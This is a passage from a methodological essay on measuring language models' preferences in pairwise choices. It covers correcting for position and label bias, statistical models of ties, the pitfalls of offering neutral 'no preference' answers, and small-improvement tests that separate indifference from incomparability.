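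The distances between values are less reliable. Suppose a model prefers X to Y by 1 logit, Y to Z by 1, and therefore X to Z by 2. With a position bias of 3 logits, the averaged shares correspond to log-odds of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.54. The first two don't add up to the third, so no set of values for X, Y and Z fits all three shares exactly. Cai and colleagues point out that an approximate fit may still be good. The Thurstonian model that Mazeika's group fitted to averaged answers probably has a similar problem, although its separate variance for each outcome gives it some flexibility.

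Comparing two models is riskier because their position biases differ, so averaging over both orders shrinks their preferences by different amounts. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that near a tie, this averaging leaves about $1 - D^2$ of a preference on the log-odds scale, where $D$ is the probability that the judge picks the first of two equally good responses minus the probability that it picks the second. If a judge picks the first one 90% of the time, $D$ is 0.8 and averaging leaves about 36% of its preference.

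Liu and colleagues estimated how strongly each of 15 judges responded to differences in quality, with and without a term for position, on prompts they hadn't used to estimate the bias. Across the judges, the logarithms of the predicted and observed shrinkage from leaving out position correlated at 0.99. Llama-4-Scout's estimated sensitivity to quality rose from 0.36 to 0.67 when the fit included position. A model that looks nearly indifferent after averaging may therefore just have a larger position bias than other models.

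### When the first option always wins

The method fails when a model picks the first option every time in both orders. Both log-odds are then infinite, so their difference is undefined. Such answers are also compatible with very different preferences. With a bias of 7, a model with no preference would pick the first option in 100 answers out of 100 in both orders about five times in six. A model with a preference of 3 for either option, enough to choose that option 95% of the time without the bias, would do so about one time in six.

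Statistical software can still return a number with some adjustment. One common fix adds half an imaginary exception to each order, but here that makes the two log-odds equal, so $d$ is 0 and the result is a tie whatever the model prefers. Liu and colleagues use a ridge penalty, which pulls estimates toward zero and keeps them finite. But when the answers can't distinguish a strong preference from none, the penalty determines the estimate.

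A rate of 100% in only one order is more useful. If the model picks the first option 100 times out of 100 when X comes first and 90 times out of 100 when Y comes first, the first rate is probably at least 97%, which puts $d$ at roughly 0.65 or more. A researcher with access to logits can avoid the problem, because logit gaps of 9 and 12 are easy to tell apart even though both produce the same answer practically every time.

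### Logits as utilities

Buchanan and Foster used this approach for the portfolio experiment they completed in July 2026. They start from the fact that the softmax rule is mathematically equivalent to a random utility model in which each token's utility is its logit. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, and the temperature sets its scale. Economists who study people have to infer utilities from choices and assume something about the noise, but researchers with an open-weight model can read the utilities directly and know what form the noise takes.

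This makes a logit a utility only in a technical sense, since it also contains the effect of position. Buchanan and Foster separate the two with a regression. If portfolio $i$ has an expected return of $\mu_i$ percent and a standard deviation of $\sigma_i$ percent, they write the gap between the logits of A and B as

$$u_A - u_B = \alpha + \kappa\left[(\mu_A - \mu_B) - \beta(R_A - R_B)\right] + \text{error}, \qquad R_i = \sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2$$

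The constant $\alpha$ is the average position bias, $\beta$ measures aversion to risk, and $\kappa$ is the number of logits per unit of value. For seven open-weight models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, the researchers read the logits on 680 pairs of portfolios in both orders and took half the difference, as in the formula for $d$. For five closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they asked about each of 400 pairs 20 times in each order and estimated the same quantities from the answers.

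All twelve models were averse to risk, with $\beta$ between 0.003 and 0.011. They differed far more in $\kappa$, from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.48 for Gemma 4. In one of the paper's example questions, option A returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and option B returns 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The fitted equation implies that Gemma 4 prefers B by 7.6 logits and Llama by only 0.12. Llama's average bias toward the first option is 0.17, which outweighs its preference for B, so its most likely answer is the first option in both orders.

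To check that the regression can recover a known preference, Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B toward two chosen values of $\beta$, 0.0001 and 0.0045. The estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both are close but miss by more than three standard errors, so the reported standard errors are too small. The test shows only that the method works when a model follows the assumed formula. The formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' logit gaps on the pairs selected for estimation, but 48% to 71% on randomly drawn pairs.

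Even with position bias removed, the preferences still changed under rewording. Presenting the same portfolios to Llama 3.1 8B in a compact table cut its estimated $\beta$ from 0.0091 to 0.00015, a value at which the model nearly ignores risk.

### Position bias at an exact tie

For two identical portfolios, $d$ should be zero and any logit gap must come from the format. At temperature 1, the score that Buchanan and Foster gave such pairs, which they call the reflexivity index, is

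$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{2}{1 + e^{|u_A - u_B|}}$$

Running the formula backwards gives the size of gap that would produce each model's average score. Comparing this with the average bias on the estimation pairs, which usually differ a lot in return or risk, shows a large difference:

| Model | Reflexivity index | Logit gap for identical portfolios | Average bias on estimation pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
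| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.4 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 1.9 | 0.59 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 3.1 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.014 | 4.9 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.001 | 7.7 | 1.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | over 10 | −0.57 |

The gaps in the third column are rough because they come from averages, and they show size but not direction. A negative bias in the last column favours the second option. In every model except Gemma 2, the bias was larger at an exact tie than on average across the estimation pairs, often by several logits.

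This matters for the finding that position decided 42% of the choices between portfolios of equal estimated value, but none when one portfolio was clearly better. A constant bias could produce that pattern by itself, since it can only mask preferences weaker than itself. In the table, the bias also seems to grow when the options have identical descriptions. This partly supports the view of Mazeika's group that a model may express neutrality by always choosing the same letter, although the model could be recognising identical descriptions as a special case.

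In their main text, Buchanan and Foster say the models show this bias only when the portfolios are exactly the same, so it has no economic consequence. But in their appendix, position decided 14% of the choices that traded return against risk, so the order did affect which portfolio was chosen.

### When the bias varies between questions

The formula for $d$ assumes only that the bias is the same in both orders of one question, so the bias can vary between questions. For example, Qwen3 8B's average bias was 0.30 toward the first option on the estimation pairs and about 1 toward the second on randomly drawn pairs. Its estimated $\beta$ was 0.0031 on both sets because the researchers had removed the bias from each pair separately.

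Pooling answers across questions before solving loses this protection. Suppose a model prefers X by 1 logit on two questions, with a bias of 3 on one and −1 on the other. Averaged over the questions, the model picks the first option 74% of the time when X comes first and 50% when Y does. Solving from these averages gives a preference of 0.53 logits, about half the true value. Estimating $d$ for each question first and then combining the estimates avoids this error. When there are few answers per question, a multilevel model can help by giving each question its own bias while pulling the noisier estimates toward the average.

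Assuming a constant bias saves questions, because Cai and colleagues show that a researcher can then estimate it without presenting any pair in both orders. Suppose the log-odds of choosing the first option are 2.5 for X before Y, 2.5 for Y before Z, and 3 for X before Z. If the preferences add up, the first two log-odds together include the bias twice and the third includes it once, so the bias is $2.5 + 2.5 - 3 = 2$. This works only if the model's preferences add up and its bias is constant, and Qwen3 8B's bias was not constant.

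A bias estimate from another task is an even weaker substitute. *BayesJudge* (2026) had models judge summaries in both orders and estimated a bias of −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where negative values favour the second summary. DeepSeek's bias was close to zero, yet in one of the setups used by Won and colleagues, the same model's majority answer was the same letter in both orders for each of the 18 dilemmas.

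Two orders can't correct a bias that depends on which option comes first. If the first position is worth $b_X$ to X and $b_Y$ to Y, half the difference in log-odds equals

$$d + \frac{b_X - b_Y}{2}$$

For example, being read first might help a vivid description more than a dull one. The calculation would then count that extra help as preference, and repeating the two prompts more times wouldn't reveal the error.

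### Separating position from label

To find out whether a model favours the first option or the letter A, a researcher has to move the letters independently. A crossed design does this by presenting each pair in four versions. Let $p$ be the bias toward the first position and $l$ the bias toward the letter A. The last column gives an invented example with $d = 0.5$, $p = 1$ and $l = 2$:

| X's position | X's label | Log-odds of choosing X | Example |
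|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | $d + p + l$ | 3.5 (97%) |
| First | B | $d + p - l$ | −0.5 (38%) |
| Second | A | $d - p + l$ | 1.5 (82%) |
| Second | B | $d - p - l$ | −2.5 (8%) |

The preference $d$ is the average of the four log-odds. The position bias $p$ is half the difference between the average with X first and the average with X second. The label bias $l$ is half the difference between the averages for the two labels. An ordinary swap uses only the top and bottom rows. It gives the right preference here, but it combines the two biases into a single bias of 3 and doesn't show that two-thirds of it comes from the letter.

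Four versions also provide a check, because there are only three unknowns. The preference calculated from the two versions that list A first should match the one calculated from the two versions that list B first. If it doesn't, the effects are not additive.

Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, used such a design to test the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The model had to say which of two sets of items was closer to a third, and the researchers varied the order and labels of the sets separately. Overall, it picked the first set 63% of the time, and the set labeled B over the one labeled C 74% of the time. The effects of order and labels interacted. GPT-4 picked the first set 54% of the time when the labels were letters, but 73% of the time when they were symbols such as % and *. Position seems to have mattered more when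 the labels gave weaker cues, so removing the letters to eliminate label bias could have increased the total bias.

An ordinary swap can even make a biased model look unbiased. If a model's position bias favours the first option by 2 logits and its label bias favours B by 2, the two cancel whenever the first option is labelled A. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) reports something close to this in a Llama 3.1 8B model trained to keep its choice under ordinary swaps. On a set of judging tasks called PreferenceBench, the trained model kept its choice 87% of the time under ordinary swaps, 63% when only the labels moved, and 67% when only the order moved. Position was the bigger problem on another set, JudgeBench, where the model kept its choice 79% of the time when only the labels moved and 46% when only the order did.

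For portfolios, Buchanan and Foster tried random tokens as labels and found no meaningful difference, which suggests that most of the bias they measured came from position rather than the labels. They don't give the figures.

### Models with explicit ties

In the equations so far, a tie is a preference of exactly zero, so even a very weak preference does not count as a tie. Statisticians have also developed models in which a tie is a separate outcome. Most of them extend the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a positive weight $\pi$ and sets the probability of choosing X over Y at $\pi_X/(\pi_X + \pi_Y)$. The preference $d$ is then $\ln(\pi_X/\pi_Y)$.

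Rao and Kupper added ties in 1967 by means of a threshold. The chooser compares two noisy values and calls a tie when the difference is too small. In 1970 Davidson instead gave the tie a weight proportional to the geometric mean of the two options' weights:

$$P(X) = \frac{\pi_X}{\pi_X + \pi_Y + \nu\sqrt{\pi_X\pi_Y}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{\pi_X\pi_Y}}{\pi_X + \pi_Y + \nu\sqrt{\pi_X\pi_Y}}$$

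The parameter $\nu$ says how readily the chooser calls a tie. Suppose X has a weight of 4, Y has a weight of 1, and $\nu$ is 1. The tie's weight is $\sqrt{4 \times 1} = 2$, and the total is 7. For comparison, the table gives the results of a Rao–Kupper model whose threshold also produces one-third ties when the options are equal:

| | X | Tie | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal options, either model | 33% | 33% | 33% |
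| X four times Y's weight, Davidson | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| X four times Y's weight, Rao–Kupper | 67% | 22% | 11% |

Under Davidson's model, the chooser still picks X four times as often as Y, while under Rao and Kupper's model the ratio rises to six. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains that Davidson's model satisfies the psychologist Duncan Luce's axiom that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on offer. According to *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), Davidson's chooser can first decide whether to call a tie and, if not, choose as if ties didn't exist, whereas the threshold in Rao and Kupper's model makes the two decisions depend on each other.

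If a language model is allowed to answer "tie", Davidson's version amounts to giving that answer a logit equal to the average of the other two answers' logits plus a constant, $\ln \nu$. Whether real models assign logits this way is an empirical question.

Davidson and Beaver added order effects in 1977 by multiplying each option's weight by a factor that depends on its position. If being first triples the weight in the example, the weights for X, Y and the tie are 12, 1 and 2 when X comes first, and 4, 3 and 2 when Y does. The odds of X over Y are then 12 to 1 in one order and 4 to 3 in the other, and their geometric mean of 4 to 1 recovers the preference, just as averaging the two log-odds did earlier. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) criticises these models for assuming that the order effect and the tendency to tie stay the same however strong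 the options are.

These models need data in which the chooser could answer "tie". In a forced choice the count of ties is zero by design, so the best estimate of $\nu$ is also zero, and Davidson's model reduces to Bradley–Terry. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) suggests that a tie model may be unnecessary when no ties occur, but in a forced choice the absence of ties is not evidence about indifference. If the chooser in the example must pick, and tosses a coin whenever it would have called a tie, it picks X $57 + 14 = 71\%$ of the time. A chooser who never sees a tie and gives X 2.5 times Y's weight also picks X 71% of the time, so we can't distinguish the two from their answers.

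Recording a tie whenever the model gives the same letter in both orders would count every preference masked by position bias as a tie.

### Repeated questions and slips

Psychologists who study human choices face a related problem. A person who chooses X on 58% of occasions may have a weak preference, or may have a definite preference that changes from day to day and occasionally slip. The true-and-error model separates these by asking the same question twice in each session. It assumes that the person's true preference stays fixed within a session and that slips are independent. If $q$ is the share of sessions in which the person truly prefers X, and $e$ is the chance of a slip, then

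$$P(X \text{ twice}) = q(1-e)^2 + (1-q)e^2, \qquad P(\text{one of each}) = 2e(1-e)$$

Suppose a person answers the same question twice in each of 100 sessions, picking X both times in 49 sessions, Y both times in 33, and one of each in 18. The 18 mixed sessions give a slip rate of 10%, and with that rate, the 49 sessions with two X answers give a $q$ of 60%. If every answer had instead been an independent draw with a 58% chance of X, about 49 sessions would have been mixed. The overall share of X is 58% in both cases, so only the repeated questions can distinguish them.

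Michael Birnbaum's *Dominance and transitivity* applied a version of this model to 220 people who judged each problem four times. This version has two slip rates per problem, so the chance of a slip can depend on which option the person truly prefers. The study tested whether people who chose a plainly worse option, or whose choices formed a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A), really had those preferences or had only made random errors.

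Language models don't fit these assumptions well. Separate calls with the same prompt don't form a session, because the answers are independent draws with the same probabilities. If a language model chooses X 58% of the time, fitting the true-and-error model will tend to produce the estimate that the language model always truly prefers X and slips 42% of the time. A share of 51% would give the same estimated preference, with a slip rate of 49%. Asking twice within one conversation creates something like a session, but the language model can read its first answer and repeat it, so the slips are no longer independent.

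Position bias is also systematic. If both questions in a session use the same order, a language model that always answers A picks the same option twice, which the analysis would treat as a perfect preference with no errors. If the second question swaps the options, the same language model picks each option once, so every session is mixed. The true-and-error model can't produce more than 50% mixed sessions, so it would fail to fit. The poor fit is a useful warning of position bias, but it doesn't reveal the preference.

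The idea may work better if each wording of a question counts as a session. Repeated answers to one wording then measure random variation, and differences between wordings show whether the preference itself changes. But a single slip rate for all wordings is hard to justify, because a new wording can change how decisive the model is. Estimating $d$ separately for each wording avoids that assumption, and the spread of the estimates shows how much the preference depends on the wording.

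## Does it help to let the model answer "no preference"?

A model that can answer "equal" or "no preference" doesn't have to break a tie to finish the task. Its answers also supply the tie counts used to fit Davidson's model. But the added option has its own position and wording, and a model can choose it for reasons unrelated to how it values the other two.

### When people can flip a coin

Experiments with people show that a forced choice can hide indecision. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given each patient's age, drinking habits and number of young dependants. One group of 60 people had to choose a patient. Another group of 62 could also answer "flip a coin", and across 15 questions they gave that answer 30% of the time.

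In one kind of pair, the patients differed only in that one had three drinks a week and the other had four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but when people could flip a coin instead, most did. Forcing a choice would therefore make people seem to have a strong preference based on one drink a week. Counterbalancing wouldn't catch this, because the choice does depend on the content of the options.

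It is also unclear how to count the coin flips. Across the 15 questions, the less popular patient's share of the answers depends on what the researcher does with them:

| Answers counted | Share for the less popular patient |
|---|---|
| Forced choice | 16.6% |
| Coin allowed, coin flips dropped | 11.3% |
| Coin allowed, each flip worth half a vote per patient | 22.7% |

Neither adjustment reproduces the forced-choice results. McElfresh and colleagues reject both at the 1% level, although their test seems to treat each person's 15 answers as independent. To match the forced-choice results, the more popular patient would have to win about 71% of the coin flips. If the two groups were alike, many people who chose the coin were leaning toward one of the patients.

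People also flip coins for different reasons. In a larger survey, McElfresh and colleagues fitted several decision rules to the answers of each of the 106 people who used the coin at least once. The rule "flip when the patients are about equally deserving" fitted best for only 29. For another 22, the best rule was to flip when both patients had a strong claim. Each fit used 20 answers, so the individual classifications are uncertain, but a neutral answer can't be assumed to mean indifference.

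### Avoiding effort and learning to sound neutral

Survey researchers have long worried that people give a neutral answer to avoid thinking. The psychologist Jon Krosnick argued in 1991 that respondents who don't want to think a question through settle for an answer that is good enough, such as "don't know". But he also counted taking the first acceptable option and choosing at random among these shortcuts. Removing the neutral answer may therefore only replace a shortcut that researchers can see with one that looks like a preference.

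A language model that answers immediately saves no effort by choosing "no preference", since it computes the logits for all the answer letters at once. But it may choose that option out of a habit learned in training. If developers reward an assistant for staying out of disputes, it could learn to say "it depends" whenever a question looks like a conflict of values, even if it consistently takes one side when it has to act.

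Training can change how often a model declines to answer. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* tested a model on questions about social groups that could not be answered from the information given, so "unknown" was correct. Safety training on pairs of better and worse responses raised the share of "unknown" answers from 80.1% to 92.8%. Training unrelated to abstaining also had a small effect. Fine-tuning on 519 short, restyled answers to ordinary prompts raised the share of questions the model answered with something other than "unknown" by 0.8 percentage points on average, while fine-tuning on the original long answers to the same prompts lowered it by 1.5 points.

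Training a model to be undecided doesn't ensure that it is undecided about the right cases. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, fine-tuned four open-weight models on 3,960 human decisions from the kidney survey, including coin flips. The models had never chosen to flip a coin before fine-tuning, and they often did afterwards. But more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they failed to flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. Some of this mismatch was unavoidable, because people differ in when they choose to flip a coin and one model can't match them all.

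### Sixteen values with and without neutral answers

*Mind the Gap* (January 2026) is the most direct test of neutral answers in research on models' values. It compares 24 models' stated priorities among 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and care, with their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. The stated priorities come from abstract questions about which of two values should generally take priority. Each dilemma describes a situation and two possible actions, and choosing an action counts as a win for the values that support it. Each method yields a ranking of the 16 values. The rank correlation between the two rankings is 1 if their order is the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

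In the expanded version, models could also answer "Equal" or "Depends". On the abstract questions, they gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. A model picking at random among the four answers would give a neutral one 50% of the time, so chance could explain the low end of that range but not easily the high end. On the dilemmas, the Llama models mostly kept choosing an action, while the 8-billion-parameter Mistral models gave neutral answers almost every time.

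The study dropped the neutral answers, ranked the values from what was left, and compared three setups:

| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Around zero or negative for many models |

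With 16 values, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be distinguishable from zero at the 5% level. Llama's two rankings therefore did not reliably agree under forced choice, but they clearly agreed once it could be neutral about abstract values. Its ranking from the dilemmas was the same in both setups, so the improvement must have come from its ranking of abstract values. We would expect this if many of its forced answers about abstract values had been tie-breaks. However, some of the improvement may have come from wording, because the forced version reproduced an earlier protocol and the expanded one used a new, more uniform set of questions.

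The collapse in the third setup is harder to interpret. *Mind the Gap* takes it as a sign that many models' preferences are weak, undetermined or dependent on context, but there may also have been too few non-neutral answers to rank the values. Sixteen values make 240 ordered pairs, or 1,200 abstract questions when each pair is asked about in five wordings. A model that is neutral 99% of the time, the most the study allowed, would leave about 12 non-neutral answers, and one that is neutral 95% of the time would leave only 60. With so few answers, a correlation near zero would be weak evidence that the model has no ranking.

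### What happens when researchers drop neutral answers

Dropping neutral answers changes which questions count. Suppose a model faces two dilemmas between honesty and care. When it has to choose, it picks honesty 95% of the time in one and 45% in the other, for an average of 70%. Now allow a neutral answer, which it gives 10% of the time in the first dilemma and 80% in the second. If the remaining answers split as before, honesty's share of them is

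$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.45}{0.9 + 0.2} \approx 0.86$$

The model's preferences haven't changed, but it seems to value honesty more because the dilemma where it was nearly undecided has mostly dropped out of the average.

The Korean model's safety training is a real example. Before the training, the model gave 1,397 stereotyped answers to 8,139 questions where "unknown" was correct. Afterwards it gave 535, almost all of them to questions it had already answered that way. Yet stereotyped answers rose from 86% to 93% of all answers other than "unknown", because answers that went against the stereotype fell by an even larger proportion. That share alone would suggest that safety training had made the model more prejudiced.

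This also makes it risky to compare two models after dropping neutral answers, since the remaining questions differ between models. It is safer to report the neutral rate alongside each option's share of all answers. A report can also give the range of results that would be possible if the neutral answers had gone to one option or the other. In the kidney experiment, the less popular patient got 8% of all answers when the coin was available. If every coin flip had gone to that patient, the share would have been 38%. The data can't narrow that range without further assumptions.

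### A ranking that survived the option to abstain

Adding a neutral answer doesn't always change a ranking. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, place or product, such as a person's nationality. They attributed the tables to different types of source, such as a government agency and a social media user, and measured how much this changed the probabilities of the answers. When the models had to pick one of the two facts, they generally trusted governments most, then newspapers, then individuals.

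The researchers then added the answer "Can't be answered" and tested every order of the tables and answers. Eleven of the 13 models ranked the four types of source exactly as before, and none of the 13 produced a circular ranking. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* found that in bias benchmarks, too, a neutral answer rarely shifts results by more than five percentage points.

The design helps explain why this ranking held up when the ones in *Mind the Gap* didn't. Schuster and colleagues read the probabilities of the answers directly, so when a model put 40% on abstaining, they could still see how it divided the other 60%. They also ranked only four types of source, using 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts.

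However, seven of the 13 models gave the new answer an average probability below 3%, even when neither table had a source and there was no reason to favour either fact. Failing to choose a neutral answer is therefore weak evidence of a preference. Qwen2.5 32B gave abstaining a probability of 59% without sources and 46% with them. For Qwen2.5 72B, the probability rose from 30% to 40% when sources were named, although they should have given it more basis for choosing.

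### Position and wording affect neutral answers too

The position of a neutral answer in the list affects how often a model chooses it. In the Korean study, the safety-trained model chose "unknown" 92.6% of the time when it came first and about 95% when it came second or third. This helps explain the switching mentioned earlier, between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of questions. The researchers had set a pass mark of 93% abstention in advance. When they tried ten ways of assigning the answer orders, the model passed under two and failed under eight.

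*Mind the Gap* always put "Equal" third and "Depends" fourth in its prompts. A model that tends to pick the fourth option when it has to guess, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did with the hidden questions, would often answer "Depends" without assessing whether the choice depends on context.

The wording of the neutral answer also matters. Dickerson and colleagues tested nine models on the kidney questions and found that they chose the coin flip far less often than people did. Replacing it with "Both patients are too similar", "I need more information" or two other phrases made little difference for most models, although it did change how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash were undecided. Models chose the neutral answer much more often in *Mind the Gap*, which used different models and questions and a neutral answer with a different meaning. "It depends" is a reasonable answer to general questions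 about privacy and truthfulness, whereas flipping a coin leaves a particular patient's life to chance.

*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (August 2026) can show when a neutral answer is wrong, because its questions have correct answers. In one task, the prompt lists 150 comparisons among 100 items, such as "a is preferred to b", and asks which of two items is preferred. If a chain of comparisons links them, the answer is determined. Otherwise the items are incomparable. The study asked either for an open answer or for a choice from a list that included "not enough information". These are the percentages of correct answers:

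| | Incomparable: open answer | Incomparable: from a list | Determined: open answer | Determined: from a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 17% | 10% |
| OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 23% | 10% |

With the list, Claude stopped inventing rankings for incomparable items, but it also stopped answering most of the questions that had an answer. Only Gemini improved without doing worse on those questions. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B look excellent on incomparable pairs mainly because they gave the same answer for nearly every pair.

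Claude made the opposite mistake in another task, which asked models to pick the allocation or matching that satisfied a given definition. When no option on the list was valid, GPT-5.2 chose "none of the above" 61% of the time, Gemini 59%, OSS-120B 56% and Claude only 3%. No model chose it when a valid option was available. Checking the options was hard, so some of these failures may be reasoning mistakes rather than reluctance to reject every option. Still, Claude's results show that a model can overuse one neutral answer and almost never use another.

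Removing a neutral answer can also make uncertainty look like agreement. The study asked whether an item was among someone's top choices when the cut-off fell in the middle of a tie. GPT-5.2 answered "uncertain" 63% of the time. When the study allowed only "yes" or "no" and asked for the list of top choices first, the model answered "yes" 90% of the time. All of these questions are about fictional agents' preferences, so the results show how models use neutral answers, not what the models prefer.

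### Four ways to record the absence of a preference

The simplest design adds a single "no preference" option. The main risk is that it counts weak preferences as ties, as the kidney experiment suggests it would for many people. It also can't separate indifference from incomparability, since both produce the same answer.

Offering "equal" and "depends" separately is meant to solve that problem, but some cases may be misclassified. In *Mind the Gap*, Gemma 3 4B answered "Equal" about 70% of the time, while Qwen3 8B mostly answered "Depends". It seems more likely that the two models use the words differently than that one is indifferent about most values and the other finds them incomparable. The "Depends" answer also covered "cannot decide" and, in one wording, a lack of details, so a researcher studying incomparability would need to offer those as separate answers.

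A third design forces a choice and then asks how strong the preference was. This keeps all the data, but it risks turning a tie-break into a preference, because the model can see its own answer and may give a high rating to an arbitrary pick. The rating may also be a default, like the 7 that GPT-4o usually gives when asked for a random number. Counterbalancing helps because if the model picks whichever option is labeled A with a strength of 7 in both orders, the ratings favor different options and cancel out. A deeper problem is that ratings and choices may come from different processes. When Ren and colleagues edited models' internal states to remove an irrelevant influence, the edit removed 56% to 86% of its effect on seven-point ratings, but only 13% to 31% of its effect on choices between two options.

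The last design follows a forced choice with the question "did you have a preference?" The model's answer may have no connection to what produced the choice, since models can accurately report neutrality while an irrelevant detail still sways their choices. When Schuster and colleagues directly asked models which source was more credible, the answers significantly contradicted the models' own behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons.

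Researchers can learn more by asking each question both ways in separate conversations, once as a forced choice and once with a neutral answer. McElfresh and colleagues needed two groups of people for this, but a model doesn't remember the other conversation, so the comparison can be made pair by pair. With every option rotated through every position, the results might be read like this:

| | Forced choice follows the content | Forced choice follows the letter |
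|---|---|---|
| Model says "no preference" | A lean that it doesn't report, as with the one extra drink | Probably a tie |
| Model picks an option | Probably a preference | A weak preference that position bias hides, or a misused neutral answer |

The test should also include pairs for which the right answer is known, such as two identical options or two options of which one is plainly better, to show how far to trust a "no preference" answer. Suppose a model says "no preference" for every true tie but also for 67% of the other pairs. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did roughly this with the list of comparisons, if all its errors were abstentions. If half of the pairs in a study are ties, only about 60% of the model's "no preference" answers will be correct.

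## Do small improvements and consistency tests reveal a real preference?

A model may say it has no preference when it has one, or fail to say so when it has none, so researchers also need checks based only on its choices. Economists and philosophers have developed two kinds. In the first, the researcher makes one option slightly better and sees whether the model then chooses it. In the second, the researcher looks for contradictions across many choices, such as taking X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. The first can distinguish a preference from a tie-break if the researcher tries a range of improvements. The second rules out random answers, but a model with an arbitrary fixed habit can pass it perfectly.

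### What a small bonus shows

Suppose a person chooses $a$ over $b$. In Savage's test, which Danan turned into a theorem, an observer then adds a small bonus to $b$. If the person was indifferent, any bonus will make her switch to $b$. If she strictly prefers $a$, some bonuses will be too small to make her switch.

Danan illustrates this with two goods, which could be apples and pears. A shopper always takes the basket with more fruit in total and, when the totals are equal, the one with more apples. She therefore takes three apples and two pears over two apples and three pears. She may care about apples, or only about the total and use apples to break ties. She may also care about neither and follow both rules out of habit. But if a sliver of pear is added to the second basket, she takes that one, so she was using apples only to break a tie.

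This conclusion assumes that her tastes don't jump when a basket changes slightly, and that for every basket there is a slightly different one she likes better. The second assumption excludes a shopper who is indifferent among all baskets. Danan also assumes that she can compare every pair. If she can't rank $a$ and $b$ and always takes $a$ in such cases, adding a tiny bonus to $b$ won't change her choice, and the observer will wrongly conclude that she strictly prefers $a$.

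### The small-improvement argument

The argument behind Raz's lawyer and clarinettist uses the same manipulation. Ronald de Sousa published a version in 1974 and Raz another in 1986. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, compares a career in accounting with one in skydiving. Applied to that pair, the argument runs:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The accounting career with a slightly higher salary is better than the same career without it.
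3. The better-paid accounting career is still not better than the skydiving career.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other.
5. So the two careers are not equally good, and neither is better.

Chang concludes that the careers are on a par, while the philosopher Boot thinks the argument supports Raz's conclusion that they are incomparable. Philosophers who think such cases come from vague language or missing knowledge dispute the argument's third step.

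With a language model, a researcher can check the first three steps by asking about each pair. The second step is easy to skip but important, because an improvement can be too small to notice. The economist Dziewulski recalls Duncan Luce's thought experiment about two cups of coffee, one with a single extra grain of sugar. A drinker who can't taste the difference will seem indifferent, however much she likes sugar. Similarly, a model that overlooks a $1 raise will treat the two careers as it did before, which could be mistaken for incomparability. Duffy and Smith (2024), in *The random thickness of indifference*, call indifference "thin" if arbitrarily small changes break it and "thick" if they don't.

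### Adding a third option

*Indifference or indecisiveness?* (Eliaz and Ok, 2006) shows that choices can distinguish indifference from an inability to rank the options, even without a neutral answer, if the observer relaxes a standard rule of consistency. Suppose the options are the accounting career, the same career with a raise, and the skydiving career. Someone indifferent between skydiving and accounting without the raise should want only accounting with the raise. Someone who can't rank those two will also rule out accounting without the raise, because the better-paid version is available, but may still accept skydiving.

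The second pattern violates the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP). Under WARP, if two options are both acceptable when offered together, adding more options can't make only one of them unacceptable. Eliaz and Ok allow this pattern and treat it as a sign of indecision.

The method requires the observer to know every option the chooser would accept, but a forced choice shows only one. The experiments in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* get around this by letting people select several options. *Indecisiveness and stochastic choice* (2022) adapts the idea to choosers whose answers vary, which is closer to sampling from a model. If the model was indifferent between the original two careers, adding the better-paid accounting career should make it pick both of them less often. If it was indecisive, the addition should mainly reduce how often it picks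 the original accounting career.

This evidence isn't conclusive. A model with a complete ranking and some noise may also split its answers between skydiving and the better-paid accounting career. The two accounting careers are nearly identical, so a model that chooses inconsistently between skydiving and one of them will do the same with the other.

### People who pay to postpone a choice

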